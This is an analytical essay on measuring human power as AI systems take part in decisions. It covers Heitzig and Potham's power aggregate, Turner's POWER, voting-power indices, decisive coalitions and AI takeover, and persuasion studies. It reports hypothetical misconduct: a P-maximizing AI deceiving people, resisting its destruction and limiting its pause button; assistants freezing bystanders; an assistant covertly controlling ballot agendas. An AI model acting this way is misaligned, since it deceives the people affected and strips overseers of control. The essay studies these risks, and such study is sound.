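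But P is not a measure of equality. When the stronger of two people goes from 3 bits to 10 and the weaker stays at 1, inequality grows and P rises. P also leaves out what the strong can do to the weak, which is part of what makes concentrated power dangerous. Heitzig and Potham did not study people's ability to influence one another's power. If someone with 10 bits could take away her neighbour's only bit tomorrow but doesn't, the neighbour's score today is unaffected.

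### How large ξ should be

The proof allows any ξ above 0. An earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), recommended a value of at least 1 to protect each person's last choice between two options. At ξ = 1, if two people have 1 bit each and one of them loses it, no gain to the other can restore the score. When both have more than 1 bit, a gain to one can make up for a loss to the other. For example, someone with many options can lose one without lowering the score if another person with equally many gains two, or if a person with twice as many gains five.

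The protection weakens quickly as the population grows. With three people at 1 bit each, one person's loss of her last choice is outweighed if the other two both rise above 2 bits. With a million others, it is outweighed if each of them goes from 2 effective options to about 2.000002. To rule out every such trade against k other people, ξ has to be at least log₂(k + 1), which is 2.3 for a resident with four neighbours and about 20 for a person among a million others. At ξ = 20, the score would depend almost entirely on the people with the least power, so a system that affects millions of people can't both protect each person's last choice and give much weight to anyone with more power.

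Maximizing P never favours pure levelling down, because P falls whenever someone loses power and nobody gains. But it can favour taking a lot of power from one person to give another a little. At ξ = 1, two people with four options each score slightly higher than one person with 1,024 and another with two, so an AI pursuing P would take 1,020 options from the first person to give the second two more. At ξ = 0.9, it would not make this trade. Heitzig and Potham concede that so much aversion to inequality might seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. That defence is persuasive if the second person's two options are prison or exile, but much less so if they are two similar consumer products.

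Each additional person with finite power also lowers P. P is −1.3 for five residents with 1 bit each and −1.6 for six, although nobody is worse off. If the dead dropped out of the sum, the death of the weakest resident would raise P. Keeping the dead on the list with zero power would remove that incentive, but not the bias against births. Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties over population ethics and who counts as human, and don't resolve them.

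### Power over time

An AI's actions affect power later as well as now, so a last formula combines the scores at successive times u, starting from the present:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣᵘ 2^(−ηP(u)))^ρ].

E is the average over possible futures, γᵣ discounts later power, η sets the aversion to uneven power over time, and ρ sets the aversion to uncertainty. The axioms permit three forms for combining power across times and three for combining it across futures, including plain averages. Heitzig and Potham choose the forms that penalise unevenness and risk because they want an AI to reduce both.

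The paper's main measure of equality combines people's power at each moment, then combines the moments. Another sensible order, which the paper offers as an alternative, is to score each person's lifetime first and then compare people. The order matters when two people take turns being powerful, because they are equals over their lives but one is weaker than the other at every moment. The main measure has practical advantages, such as producing a score for the present, but the alternative better fits the view that rotation in office makes people equal.

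### Averaging over rewards

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, had already defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They wanted to work out whether capable AI agents would tend to seek it. Their measure, written POWER, draws a random reward for every state of the world, finds the best the agent could do, and averages over the draws:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

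V* is the total discounted reward an optimal agent would collect starting from state s. Subtracting R(s), the reward for s itself, leaves only the reward the agent can still affect, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If the agent can move in one step to any of n states and stay there, its POWER is the expected value of the highest of n draws, which is n/(n + 1). This is 0.5 for one state, 0.67 for two and 0.999 for a thousand.

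Going from one reachable state to two raises POWER by 0.17, while going from 1,000 to 2,000 raises it by 0.0005. Both steps add 1 bit to Heitzig and Potham's individual power. POWER also assumes an agent that never makes a mistake, so it suits an advanced AI better than a tired patient. It describes a single agent and has no rule for combining the power of several people.

POWER depends on which rewards go into the average. Turner and colleagues point out that if only the shutdown state carries a reward, an agent has the most POWER when it is shut down. They therefore prove results about "most" rewards. They take any distribution of rewards, swap them between states in every possible way, and count how often each position has more POWER than another. If one position offers all the options of another, apart from relabelling, it has more POWER at least as often as it has less.

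Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that such counts are poor evidence of what an agent will do. A man is no more likely to harm an old lady just because there are more ways to harm her, such as robbery, blackmail or murder, than to help her across the street. This objection concerns motives, so it doesn't undermine POWER as a measure of ability. His second example is a more serious problem for POWER. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most rewards favour going there, even if all the agent can do there is count sheep.

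The human equivalent of Dreamland would be a prison with a thousand identical cells and a door between every pair of cells. An inmate's POWER would be 0.999. If each cell counted as a separate goal, she would have about 10 bits of power on Heitzig and Potham's measure, which is more than most people have over where they live.

In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner (writing as turntrout) answers a similar worry by saying that the number of states is a fact about how an agent represents its world, so a claim that some ending comes in countless variants can be false. This answer works for an AI whose design is known. Nobody has a comparable list of states for human beings, and an analyst who measures people's power has to decide which differences matter to those people.

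### Choosing the goals

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents will choose without some assumption about their goals. A version of his example has four possible outcomes. In the first position, a person can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, she can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. Someone who dreads one outcome and is happy with the others prefers the first position. Someone who wants only one outcome prefers the second, where she can get it with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3.

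Even a correct ranking can lead to wrong predictions about behaviour. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that an action leading to more POWER need not be optimal for more reward functions, because acquiring power can be a detour from earning reward.

Heitzig and Potham's formula gives a complete ranking, but the ranking can reverse when the list of goals changes. With ζ = 2, if each possible goal is to reach one of the four outcomes, the first position scores −1.17 bits and the second scores 0. If each goal is to avoid one of them, the first scores 2 bits and the second 1.47.

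The list of goals also determines whether the formula measures freedom or power over others. If a resident's goals concern only her own clinic, she has 1 bit at ε = 0. If the goals are instead all 32 ways of distributing five residents between two clinics, she controls one choice out of five and the rest are random, so she has −3 bits. A mayor who assigns everyone has 5. To look harmless, a firm could leave other people's outcomes off its own list of goals.

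Heitzig and Potham recognise that a badly chosen or manipulated list of goals could distort the scores. They suggest treating every state in the AI's model of the world as a possible goal. Nobody would then choose the list, but the problem of the inmate with a thousand cells would return, because her score would depend on how finely the model divides up the prison.

### An AI that pursues the aggregate

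Heitzig and Potham propose that an AI should be more likely to choose actions that score higher on long-term human power. They advise against always choosing the highest-scoring action, because the formulas almost certainly miss some important aspects of power. They also derive several kinds of behaviour from small models.

Such an AI would limit the number of options it offers, because people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. In the model, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably a person picks what she wants. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19 options. She would then get what she wanted only 53 per cent of the time, so the limit hardly protects her from being overwhelmed.

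The AI would also ask people to confirm their orders. If a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time and her discount factor is 0.99, asking once raises her capability from 0.89 to 0.96, but asking a second time lowers it slightly because of the delay. The AI would announce in advance how it will respond to commands, so that people can plan better. It would usually split money equally between two people, unless power grew very steeply with wealth.

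Other predictions are less comforting. The AI might give people false beliefs about one another if the truth would make them cooperate less. Its power might grow faster than theirs, for instance if it made discoveries that only it could understand. P would not include this growth because AI systems aren't in the sum. The AI would usually let people pause it but would prevent them from destroying it, because they would then permanently lose its help. In one simulation, it kept the pause button working only if the chance that someone would press it at any step was below about 1 in 11.

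### Tests in small worlds

The experiments so far are tiny. Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a grid where a locked door kept a person from most of the cells. The robot did not know which cell the person wanted to reach. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This shows that the individual score can produce helpful behaviour, but the experiment doesn't test the weighting between people because the grid had only one person in it.

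In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied two simulated people with competing interests, a user and a bystander. They placed both in small grids with movable boxes and trained an assistant to help only the user. They measured each person's power as the mutual information between that person's actions and the state of the grid three steps later. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the assistant left the bystander with less power than an assistant acting at random would have.

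Assistants disempowered the bystander in 27 to 96 per cent of the grids, depending on their abilities and objective. Both extremes came from assistants that could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. The one that tried to infer the user's goal and help with it disempowered him in 96 per cent of grids, while the one that maximised the user's power did so in 27 per cent. Yang and colleagues suspect that the first assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze him to remove it. The second expected him to move at random, so it gained little by stopping him. Some assistants also did harm by doing nothing, leaving a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing him was of no use to the user.

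Yang and colleagues then rewarded the assistant for the sum of both people's power. In the 106 grids where the user-only assistant had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's power in 52 per cent of cases and made no significant difference in the rest, and the user reached fewer goals. A plain sum doesn't favour the weaker person, since 3 bits and 1 bit add up to the same as 2 and 2. It would take fairly little work to test on these grids whether P would have helped more of the trapped bystanders, and how much users would lose.

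### Power at the AI's discretion

If an AI kept everyone's power high and nearly equal, people would have that power only because the AI maintained it, much as a slave's comforts depend on a kindly master. The formulas don't measure this dependence, because they calculate each person's capabilities from what the AI will actually do. For example, a resident at ε = 0.8 whose assistant always recommends the clinic she wants has a full bit of power.

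As a partial remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume that it may break down or turn against people. If the assistant has a 0.1 chance of being hostile, the resident has a 0.92 chance of getting the clinic she wants, and her power falls to 0.76 bits. The AI then has a reason to keep her from depending on it. But the size of the correction depends on the probability of corruption, which the AI's builders would have to supply for their own product.

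The proposal seems safer as a limit than as a goal. In an appendix, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* describes an assistant that does what its user asks, but only if it doesn't expect long-term human power to fall below its present level. People's wishes would decide what the assistant does, and the formula would only rule out some actions. The user could switch off even a very useful assistant if the rule exempted that decision. Without the exemption, an assistant that had made itself indispensable would have to count its own shutdown as a loss of human power.

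## Power over shared decisions when AI takes part

A resident can choose her clinic alone, but her vote on a town matter changes the result only when the other four residents split evenly. This happens in 6 of the 16 ways they can vote. If each of them is equally likely to vote for A or B, independently of the rest, her vote is decisive with probability 0.375.

Lionel Penrose proposed this probability as a measure of voting power in 1946, and John Banzhaf rediscovered it in 1965. The probability equals Dahl's difference M for a single ballot, because changing the ballot changes the result exactly when the others are tied. Dividing each voter's probability by the sum of all voters' probabilities gives the Banzhaf index, which expresses power as a share. Each resident's share is a fifth, so the effective number of actors is 5.

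According to *Measuring a Priori Voting Power* (2023), the measure assumes that voters decide independently and that each is as likely to vote for a proposal as against it. It describes "a priori" power, which is the power the voting rules give someone before anything is known about people's opinions.

### Handing votes to an assistant

If two residents let the firm's assistant vote for them and the firm casts both votes the same way, the firm is decisive unless the three remaining residents all agree, so its probability of being decisive is 0.75. A remaining resident is decisive only if the other two both vote against the firm, which has a probability of 0.25. The firm therefore has half the voting power and each remaining resident has a sixth, so the effective number of actors is 3. If a third resident also lets the assistant vote, the firm has a majority and decides alone.

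| Votes the firm casts | Firm's chance of being decisive | Each remaining resident's chance | Effective number of actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 3 or more | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first handover makes no difference to the other residents, because the firm takes one voter's place. The third handover takes away all the remaining power of two residents who never used the assistant.

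In the table, residents who hand over their votes have no power, which may be too simple. *Power in Liquid Democracy* (2020) studies systems where people can pass their votes to someone else, who can pass them on again. It argues that a person in the middle of a chain also has power, because she controls the votes others gave her. If Ada collected Ben's vote and gave both votes to the assistant, she could reduce the firm's probability from 0.75 to 0 by taking them back. But she has this power only if she can withdraw them before the vote and is paying enough attention to know when she should.

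In the town as first described, residents keep their votes, but each follows the assistant's recommendation with probability ε. At ε = 0.8, three or more of them follow it 94 per cent of the time. The firm's influence over the result, which also counts cases with fewer followers, is 0.98, compared with 0.8 over one resident's choice of clinic. A resident's own wish changes the result with a probability of only 0.01, because she has to think for herself when exactly two of her neighbours vote against the advice. She therefore keeps only about a fortieth of her control over the vote, compared with a fifth of her control over her clinic. An analyst who looked only at the ballots would still put her voting power at 0.375.

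### A thousand votes in a million

The firm's advantage grows with the size of the electorate. When ε is small, its influence over a majority vote is roughly ε times the sum of all voters' chances of being decisive. In the town, that sum is 5 × 0.375, or 1.875, so at ε = 0.1 the firm's influence is about 0.19. With n voters, each has a chance of about √(2/(πn)) of being decisive, so the sum grows with the square root of n. In an electorate of a million, each voter's chance is about 0.0008 and the sum is about 800.

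If a firm cast 1,000 of 1,000,001 votes and everyone else voted at random between two options, the firm would decide the outcome 68 per cent of the time, because the other votes would usually come within about 1,000 of a tie. If each of the other voters instead chose option A with probability 0.51, A would lead by about 20,000 votes and the firm's 1,000 would almost never matter.

Some critics reject the whole approach because it depends so heavily on the assumption of even odds. *In Defence of Voting Power Analysis* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) replies to Albert, who called the approach measurement without theory. *A priori voting power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) discusses the objection that a priori power is worthless or can't be applied to actual politics.

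Assuming that each voter is equally likely to choose either side makes sense for someone writing a constitution, who can't know what people will want in fifty years and shouldn't favour one side. Someone auditing an AI firm before a particular election can use polls instead, but those polls may already reflect the advice of the firm's assistant. If the polls show a lopsided electorate, the auditor should check whether the firm helped to cause this before concluding that it has no influence.

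### When a share falls as power rises

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different index in 1954. Voters join a coalition one at a time, in every possible order, and a voter's index is the fraction of orders in which her arrival gives the coalition enough votes to win. In the town where the firm casts two votes, their index gives the same shares as the Banzhaf index. In a town of seven where the firm casts three, the firm's share is 0.6 on their index and 0.64 on Banzhaf's.

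Felsenthal and Machover distinguish two kinds of voting power. One is a voter's influence over whether a proposal passes, and the other is the voter's expected share of a prize that the winners divide. Penrose's probability measures influence, while the Shapley–Shubik index is usually better for measuring an expected share. Control over a town's decisions is a matter of influence, so Penrose's probability is the better choice here.

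When that probability is converted to a share, however, a firm's share can fall even as it gains votes. Suppose one firm casts six votes, a rival firm casts five, and five residents cast one each. A proposal needs 11 of the 16 votes. The first firm is decisive with probability 0.516, which is 47.8 per cent of the sum of all voters' probabilities. If one of the residents gives the firm her vote, its probability rises to 0.531 but its share falls to 47.2 per cent. *Postulates and Paradoxes of Relative Voting Power* calls this kind of result the bloc paradox and finds the Shapley–Shubik index immune to it. On that index, the firm's share rises from 0.524 to 0.533. An auditor who tracks a firm as it collects votes should therefore report the probability alongside any share.

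### Decisive coalitions

Another way to describe power over a vote is to list the groups that can win it, without using probabilities. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) take this approach in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for RAND, an American policy research organisation. They draw on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. A coalition is decisive if it can settle a decision when its members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive.

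Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition, meaning how many of their members are people and how many are AI systems. In the town, the minimal coalitions change as follows:

| Votes the firm casts | Minimal decisive coalitions | Of these, all-human |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ten of three | 10 |
| 1 | Ten of three | 4 |
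| 2 | Three of two, one of three | 1 |
| 3 or more | The firm alone | 0 |

A change in the composition of the decisive groups is the earliest sign that power is concentrating. When the firm casts one vote, the effective number of actors and the size of the minimal coalitions are unchanged, but the number of all-human minimal coalitions falls from ten to four. One way to measure composition is to count the decisive groups of any size that include the firm. The firm belongs to 11 of the 16 when it casts one vote, 7 of the 8 when it casts two, and all of them when it casts three.

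One advantage of these counts over Penrose's measure is that they don't depend on even odds. But in a large electorate they can miss much of a voter's influence. A firm with 1,000 of 1,000,001 votes still needs 499,001 other voters to form a majority, so the minimal coalitions are almost as large as before and almost entirely human. Their size doesn't show that the firm would decide most close elections.

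### One coalition that decides everything

The model's end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. Moon and Boudreaux treat this state as the point of irreversibility and suggest measuring how far a society is from it.

A single coalition also appears in older work on social choice. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. Such a rule must follow any unanimous preference and must compare two options using only how people rank those two. If two coalitions are each decisive under such a rule, the people who belong to both are also decisive. Repeating this step shrinks the decisive group to one person, whom Arrow called a dictator. If only the group's strict preferences, and not its ties, have to be consistent, there is still just one minimal decisive coalition, but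 it can have several members.

Majority rule avoids this by giving up consistency. Suppose the town's five residents can build a library, a pool or a park. Two rank them library, pool, park; two rank them pool, park, library; and one ranks them park, library, pool. The library beats the pool by three votes to two, the pool beats the park by four to one, and the park beats the library by three to two, so there is no stable winner. Any three residents form a minimal coalition, which gives the town ten of them.

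A single coalition can also be harmless. If the town acted only by unanimous agreement, its one minimal coalition would be all five residents, who would have equal power. That would be much less alarming than a single coalition made up of one firm, so measuring how concentrated power is requires knowing who belongs to the coalitions as well as how many there are.

### How AI changes the coalitions

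Moon and Boudreaux identify three pathways by which AI reduces people's collective control. People can lose their role in decisions, AI systems can gain one, or AI systems can shape which alternatives reach the people who decide. A small change to the town's vote can represent each pathway:

| Change | Minimal decisive coalitions | Of these, all-human | Chance that a voting resident is decisive |
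|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ten of three | 10 | 0.375 |
| Two residents lose their votes | Three of two | 3 | 0.5 |
| Two separate AI systems get votes | 35 of four | 5 | 0.31 |
| The assistant chooses which proposals reach a vote | Ten of four | 0 | 0.19 |

An average of voting power should include people who have lost their votes. If it covers only current voters, it rises when two residents lose their votes, because the remaining voters become more powerful, and this could be mistaken for an improvement. If two AI systems get votes and both follow one firm's instructions, they should count as one actor with two votes. Otherwise power could appear to be more widely spread, because the minimal coalitions become larger when the systems get votes.

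In the last row, the residents keep all their votes but can pass a proposal only if the assistant puts it on the ballot. The assistant therefore belongs to every minimal coalition, although it never votes. Here, too, the coalitions grow, from three members to four. An analyst has to include the proposals the assistant might withhold, because a list based only on the votes that took place would still show ten coalitions of three residents.

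The assistant can also use the order of voting. If it chose which two of the library, pool and park the residents voted on first, with the winner facing the third, it could get whichever project it wanted by saving that one for last. The residents would vote honestly each time, and a majority would approve each result. Voting-power indices usually start with a fixed yes-or-no question, so they leave out this influence. *Voting Power*, a survey of the indices, points to ways of extending them to more complex decisions.

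In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes agenda control as the most subtle of the three pathways, because people wouldn't know about options the AI had excluded. An analyst would also struggle to find those options.

### What would make the end state irreversible

A list of coalitions doesn't show whether the coalitions can change. Suppose three residents have given the firm their votes, so that it now decides everything. If they can take their votes back at any time, the firm could soon decide nothing. If the firm also decides whether they may take their votes back, it can keep them for good. Whether the end state is permanent therefore depends on whether "all choices" includes the choice of who decides.

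*Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) studies votes about the voting rule itself. A rule is self-maintaining if no other rule could replace it in a vote held under the existing rule. Dictatorship is self-maintaining if the dictator prefers to stay in charge, but rules that give power to several people can be too.

Suppose each of the five residents is equally likely to want either outcome, independently of the others. Under majority rule, each gets the result she wants with probability 0.69. Three residents could vote to exclude the other two, which would raise their own probability to 0.75 and lower the others' to 0.5. No two of the three could then both gain by excluding the third, and the two excluded residents could not vote themselves back in. If people cared only about getting their way, the town could become stuck with a council of three. Power can therefore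 become hard to recover even without AI, and well before a single coalition decides everything.

RAND gives three reasons why people might be unable to take power back from AI systems. The systems would have to agree to return it, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be expensive and complicated. Only the first has much to do with coalitions. The other two could prevent a town from taking power back even if its residents had the legal right to switch the assistant off.

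For this reason, Moon and Boudreaux's recommendation that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making seems more useful than the end state. Organisations could restore it only if they had kept the necessary expertise, institutional knowledge and ways of deliberating. The town could run its affairs without the assistant for a month each year and record which decisions were late or went wrong. Such a test would reveal lost skills while there was still time to relearn them.

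### Finding the coalitions in real institutions

A share register or a council's rules make it easy to list decisive coalitions. Many decisions that AI takes part in have no such record or rules. When a hospital sends a patient home, a doctor signs the form, but a nurse may object, an insurer may refuse to pay for another night, and a manager may need the bed. Each can sometimes change the decision, and who prevails can differ from one patient to the next. Moon and Boudreaux say their metrics apply to a wide variety of decision-making processes, but in a case like this the analyst would first have to decide who counts as a member.

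Formal authority can also differ from actual power. An official who must approve every recommendation formally belongs to every decisive coalition, but if she approves everything without reading it, she isn't part of the coalition that actually decides. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* reports that researchers fear AI users in general will come to approve things just as thoughtlessly.

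RAND suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. It gives more weight to trends than to any single measurement, because each decision to delegate may be reasonable by itself. Override rates are the easiest of these to collect, but perhaps also the most easily misread. In the town, if the assistant recommends clinics at random, residents override it half the time at ε = 0 and a tenth of the time at ε = 0.8. But they never override the chameleon assistant, so an assistant with no influence can have the lowest override rate.

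Randomising a few recommendations, where a mistake would do little harm, would again separate influence from correlation. Boudreaux and Moon's work at RAND may lead to something similar. They are developing "agency audits", which would assess how each new AI model affects people's decisions in the settings where they use it.

### Requiring people to take part

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. The minimum would vary with how much legitimacy and reversibility each area needs. One precedent is the November 2024 agreement between the American and Chinese leaders that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) calls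 the agreement modest in scope but a possible foundation for further talks.

A requirement of this kind could mean that every decisive coalition must include a person, so that AI systems can't act alone, or that at least one decisive coalition must consist entirely of people, so that people can act without AI. In an ordinary majority vote with an odd number of votes, the two requirements are equivalent, because if the AI systems can't win by themselves, the people can. They differ when the assistant controls the ballot. Every minimal decisive coalition then includes three residents, which would satisfy a high minimum for human presence, but the residents can't adopt anything the assistant withholds. For nuclear weapons, the important protection is that no coalition without a person can order their use. A town that wants to govern itself also needs a coalition of residents that can put a proposal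 on the ballot.

Even when both conditions hold, requiring only one person per coalition allows a lot of concentration. If the firm casts two of the town's five votes, every minimal coalition includes at least one resident and one is all-human, but the firm is decisive three-quarters of the time. Requiring at least two people would prevent the firm from casting two votes but still allow it to cast one.

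If only careful organisations adopted a threshold, the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe would probably also lead them to weaken it over time, so regulators would have to apply the threshold to all competitors in a market.

The people present also need the time and information to disagree. Suppose several officials must all approve a recommendation. Each independently accepts 95 per cent of recommendations without checking, but always catches a bad one when she checks. A bad recommendation gets past one official with probability 0.95 and past two with probability 0.90. The probability falls below a half only with at least fourteen officials. Giving one official enough time to check every second recommendation would do about as well.

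## Measurements made on deployed AI systems

The officials' 95 per cent and the residents' reliance rate of 0.8 are invented. To measure the influence of a real system, researchers must change what the system does and observe how people respond. Computer scientists have done this with search engines, using a definition from research on prediction.

### Performative power

Some predictions change the outcomes they predict, as when a navigation app forecasts a clear road and drivers fill it. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains a measure of power based on this effect, using traffic as an example. A platform's power is how much it could change traffic patterns by changing the predictions it publishes.

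Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as the largest average change in people's behaviour that the firm could cause by changing its algorithm:

P = max over f of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is what user u does under the present algorithm, and z_f(u) is what the same user would do if the firm switched to algorithm f. The analyst chooses the distance, which might be the difference in minutes spent watching radical videos.

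In the town example, the distance is 1 if a resident ends up at a different clinic and 0 otherwise. If the firm recommends A to everyone and could recommend B instead, switching would send each resident to a different clinic with probability 0.8, so P is 0.8, equal to Dahl's difference. If the firm's only alternative were silence, P would be 0.4, the same as Dahl's difference when the comparison is with no assistant.

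Because P is an average, an algorithm change that completely redirects one resident in five gets the same score as one that shifts each of the five by a fifth. Like Dahl's measure, P also does not depend on how many users a firm has.

Performative power is attractive mainly for practical reasons. It doesn't require defining a market, which is where competition authorities usually start. Defining one is hard when a platform charges its users nothing and deals with viewers, video makers and advertisers at once. Performative power is also defined as the largest effect the platform could have by changing its algorithm, so the effect of any single change is a lower bound on it. An auditor can therefore get a useful figure without finding the most harmful algorithm.

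Hardt and colleagues also studied a theoretical model in which a firm scores people, who can put effort or money into changing themselves to get a better score. A monopolist can induce people to put in up to the full value of its service, and it has the most power if it can treat each person differently. But two firms that offer perfect substitutes can both have zero power, because a firm that asks for more than its rival loses its users. This suggests that competition could limit the power of AI firms, provided people notice what a firm asks of them. A resident who can't tell that her assistant has started favouring clinic A has no reason to switch.

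### Demoting a search result

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Much of the case depended on how many clicks a website loses when it moves down the page. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured this without Google's cooperation, using a browser extension that randomly rearranged the results each time a participant searched. The extension collected about 57,000 queries from more than 80 people over five months.

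Swapping the first two results on Google cut clicks on the original top result by 42 per cent, and swapping the first and third cut them by more than 50 per cent. When the extension demoted the top result and added advertisements or shopping boxes, those clicks fell by 66 per cent. The effects on Bing were larger but less certain, because participants used it less.

These are relative losses, so converting them to Dahl's units requires the usual click rate. A 42 per cent loss is a difference of 0.21 if half of all searchers normally click on the first result, and 0.084 if a fifth do. Either figure is a lower bound on how much Google could change that website's traffic. The extension changed the page for only a few dozen people, so the experiment can't show how websites would react to a permanent change.

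There doesn't seem to be an equivalent experiment on an AI assistant in everyday use. The method would carry over in part, since an extension could reorder the clinics in a chatbot's answer. Recording the outcome would be harder, because instead of clicking a search result, the user may phone a clinic a week later.

### Conversations that persuade

Most experiments on AI influence recruit people, instruct an AI to persuade some of them, and compare them with a control group. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest, recruited 76,977 UK adults and tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved people's agreement with a political statement by 11.8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A month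 after conversations with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

A shift of this kind differs slightly from a Dahl difference, which compares the probabilities of a response. An average shift of ten points could mean that one person in ten went from total opposition to total support, or that everyone went from 30 to 40. In the second case, nobody crossed the midpoint, so a vote would come out the same.

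Signing a petition is a response in Dahl's sense. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models ask UK adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. They counted a signature only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the persuasive conversation raised the chance of signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study (M = 0.128) and 19.7 in another (M = 0.197).

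The models and prompts that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, and across eight persuasion strategies it was 0.18. With only eight strategies, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so these figures don't rule out a moderate link. But supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for producing signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the effect on signing was mainly among people who did. Many campaigns win by getting sympathisers to act, and an auditor who measured only opinions could therefore miss an AI system that does this.

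The researchers paid participants, and M describes only people who have the conversation. If a campaign could persuade one person in twenty to chat with its AI for seven minutes, an effect of 0.197 on those people would raise signing in the whole population by about one percentage point. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the main difficulty is getting people to engage. An assistant that millions of people already consult has less of this problem than a campaign that has to find an audience.

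The models would rarely refuse to help a political campaign that has an audience. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), researchers assigned four chatbots to argue for immigration or against the minimum wage, and the chatbots complied in every conversation.

### Persuasion compared with human experts

The effect of a persuasive AI looks smaller if the alternative is a skilled person arguing the same case. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 text conversations in which an AI system or a human tried to persuade someone. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

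| AI compared with | Extra shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| A neutral chat | about 12.9 |
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 8.2 |
| The best tenth in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters coached on the AI's methods | 4.1 |

A regulator should use the first row to assess how AI affects voters who would otherwise hear from nobody, and the second to assess what a campaign gains by replacing its volunteers with AI.

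Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the different groups of humans. In a separate test with real money, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

Most of the advantage seems to come from speed and volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The AI did no better than the coached debaters when it was limited to human length and speed. The advantage might therefore not carry over to spoken conversation, where the AI couldn't deliver 294 words in an instant.

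### Trust with and without feedback

Participants in these experiments usually used an AI they had not used before, whereas people use the same assistant for months. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) varied how often the assistant had been right. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability and similar subjects, then discussed five of them with an AI. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group.

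When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, a helpful assistant persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and an unhelpful one, which had always been wrong, 21 per cent. When they didn't see the answer, the helpful assistant persuaded them 38 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 per cent, and the assistant's record made no clear difference. In another experiment with feedback, participants followed AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent.

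The earlier doubt about Oberman's model was that people would stop listening to an assistant that kept sending them to the wrong clinic. These results suggest that they would, but only if they found out the clinic was wrong, and a patient who recovers slowly at clinic A rarely learns how she would have done at B.

The experiments also contradict the model, in which reliance starts low and grows. Participants' reliance began high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. However, five conversations in one sitting can't show how reliance changes over a year. The model also gets some support from the finding that flattery, which builds reliance in the model, was the tactic most associated with success.

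The 83 per cent figure probably overestimates ε, because some participants would have changed their answers after five more minutes of thinking alone. Correcting for this would require a control group with no adviser.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Laboratory experiments use tasks that the researchers choose. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 to see what people choose to hand over to an assistant. It defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't match her values.

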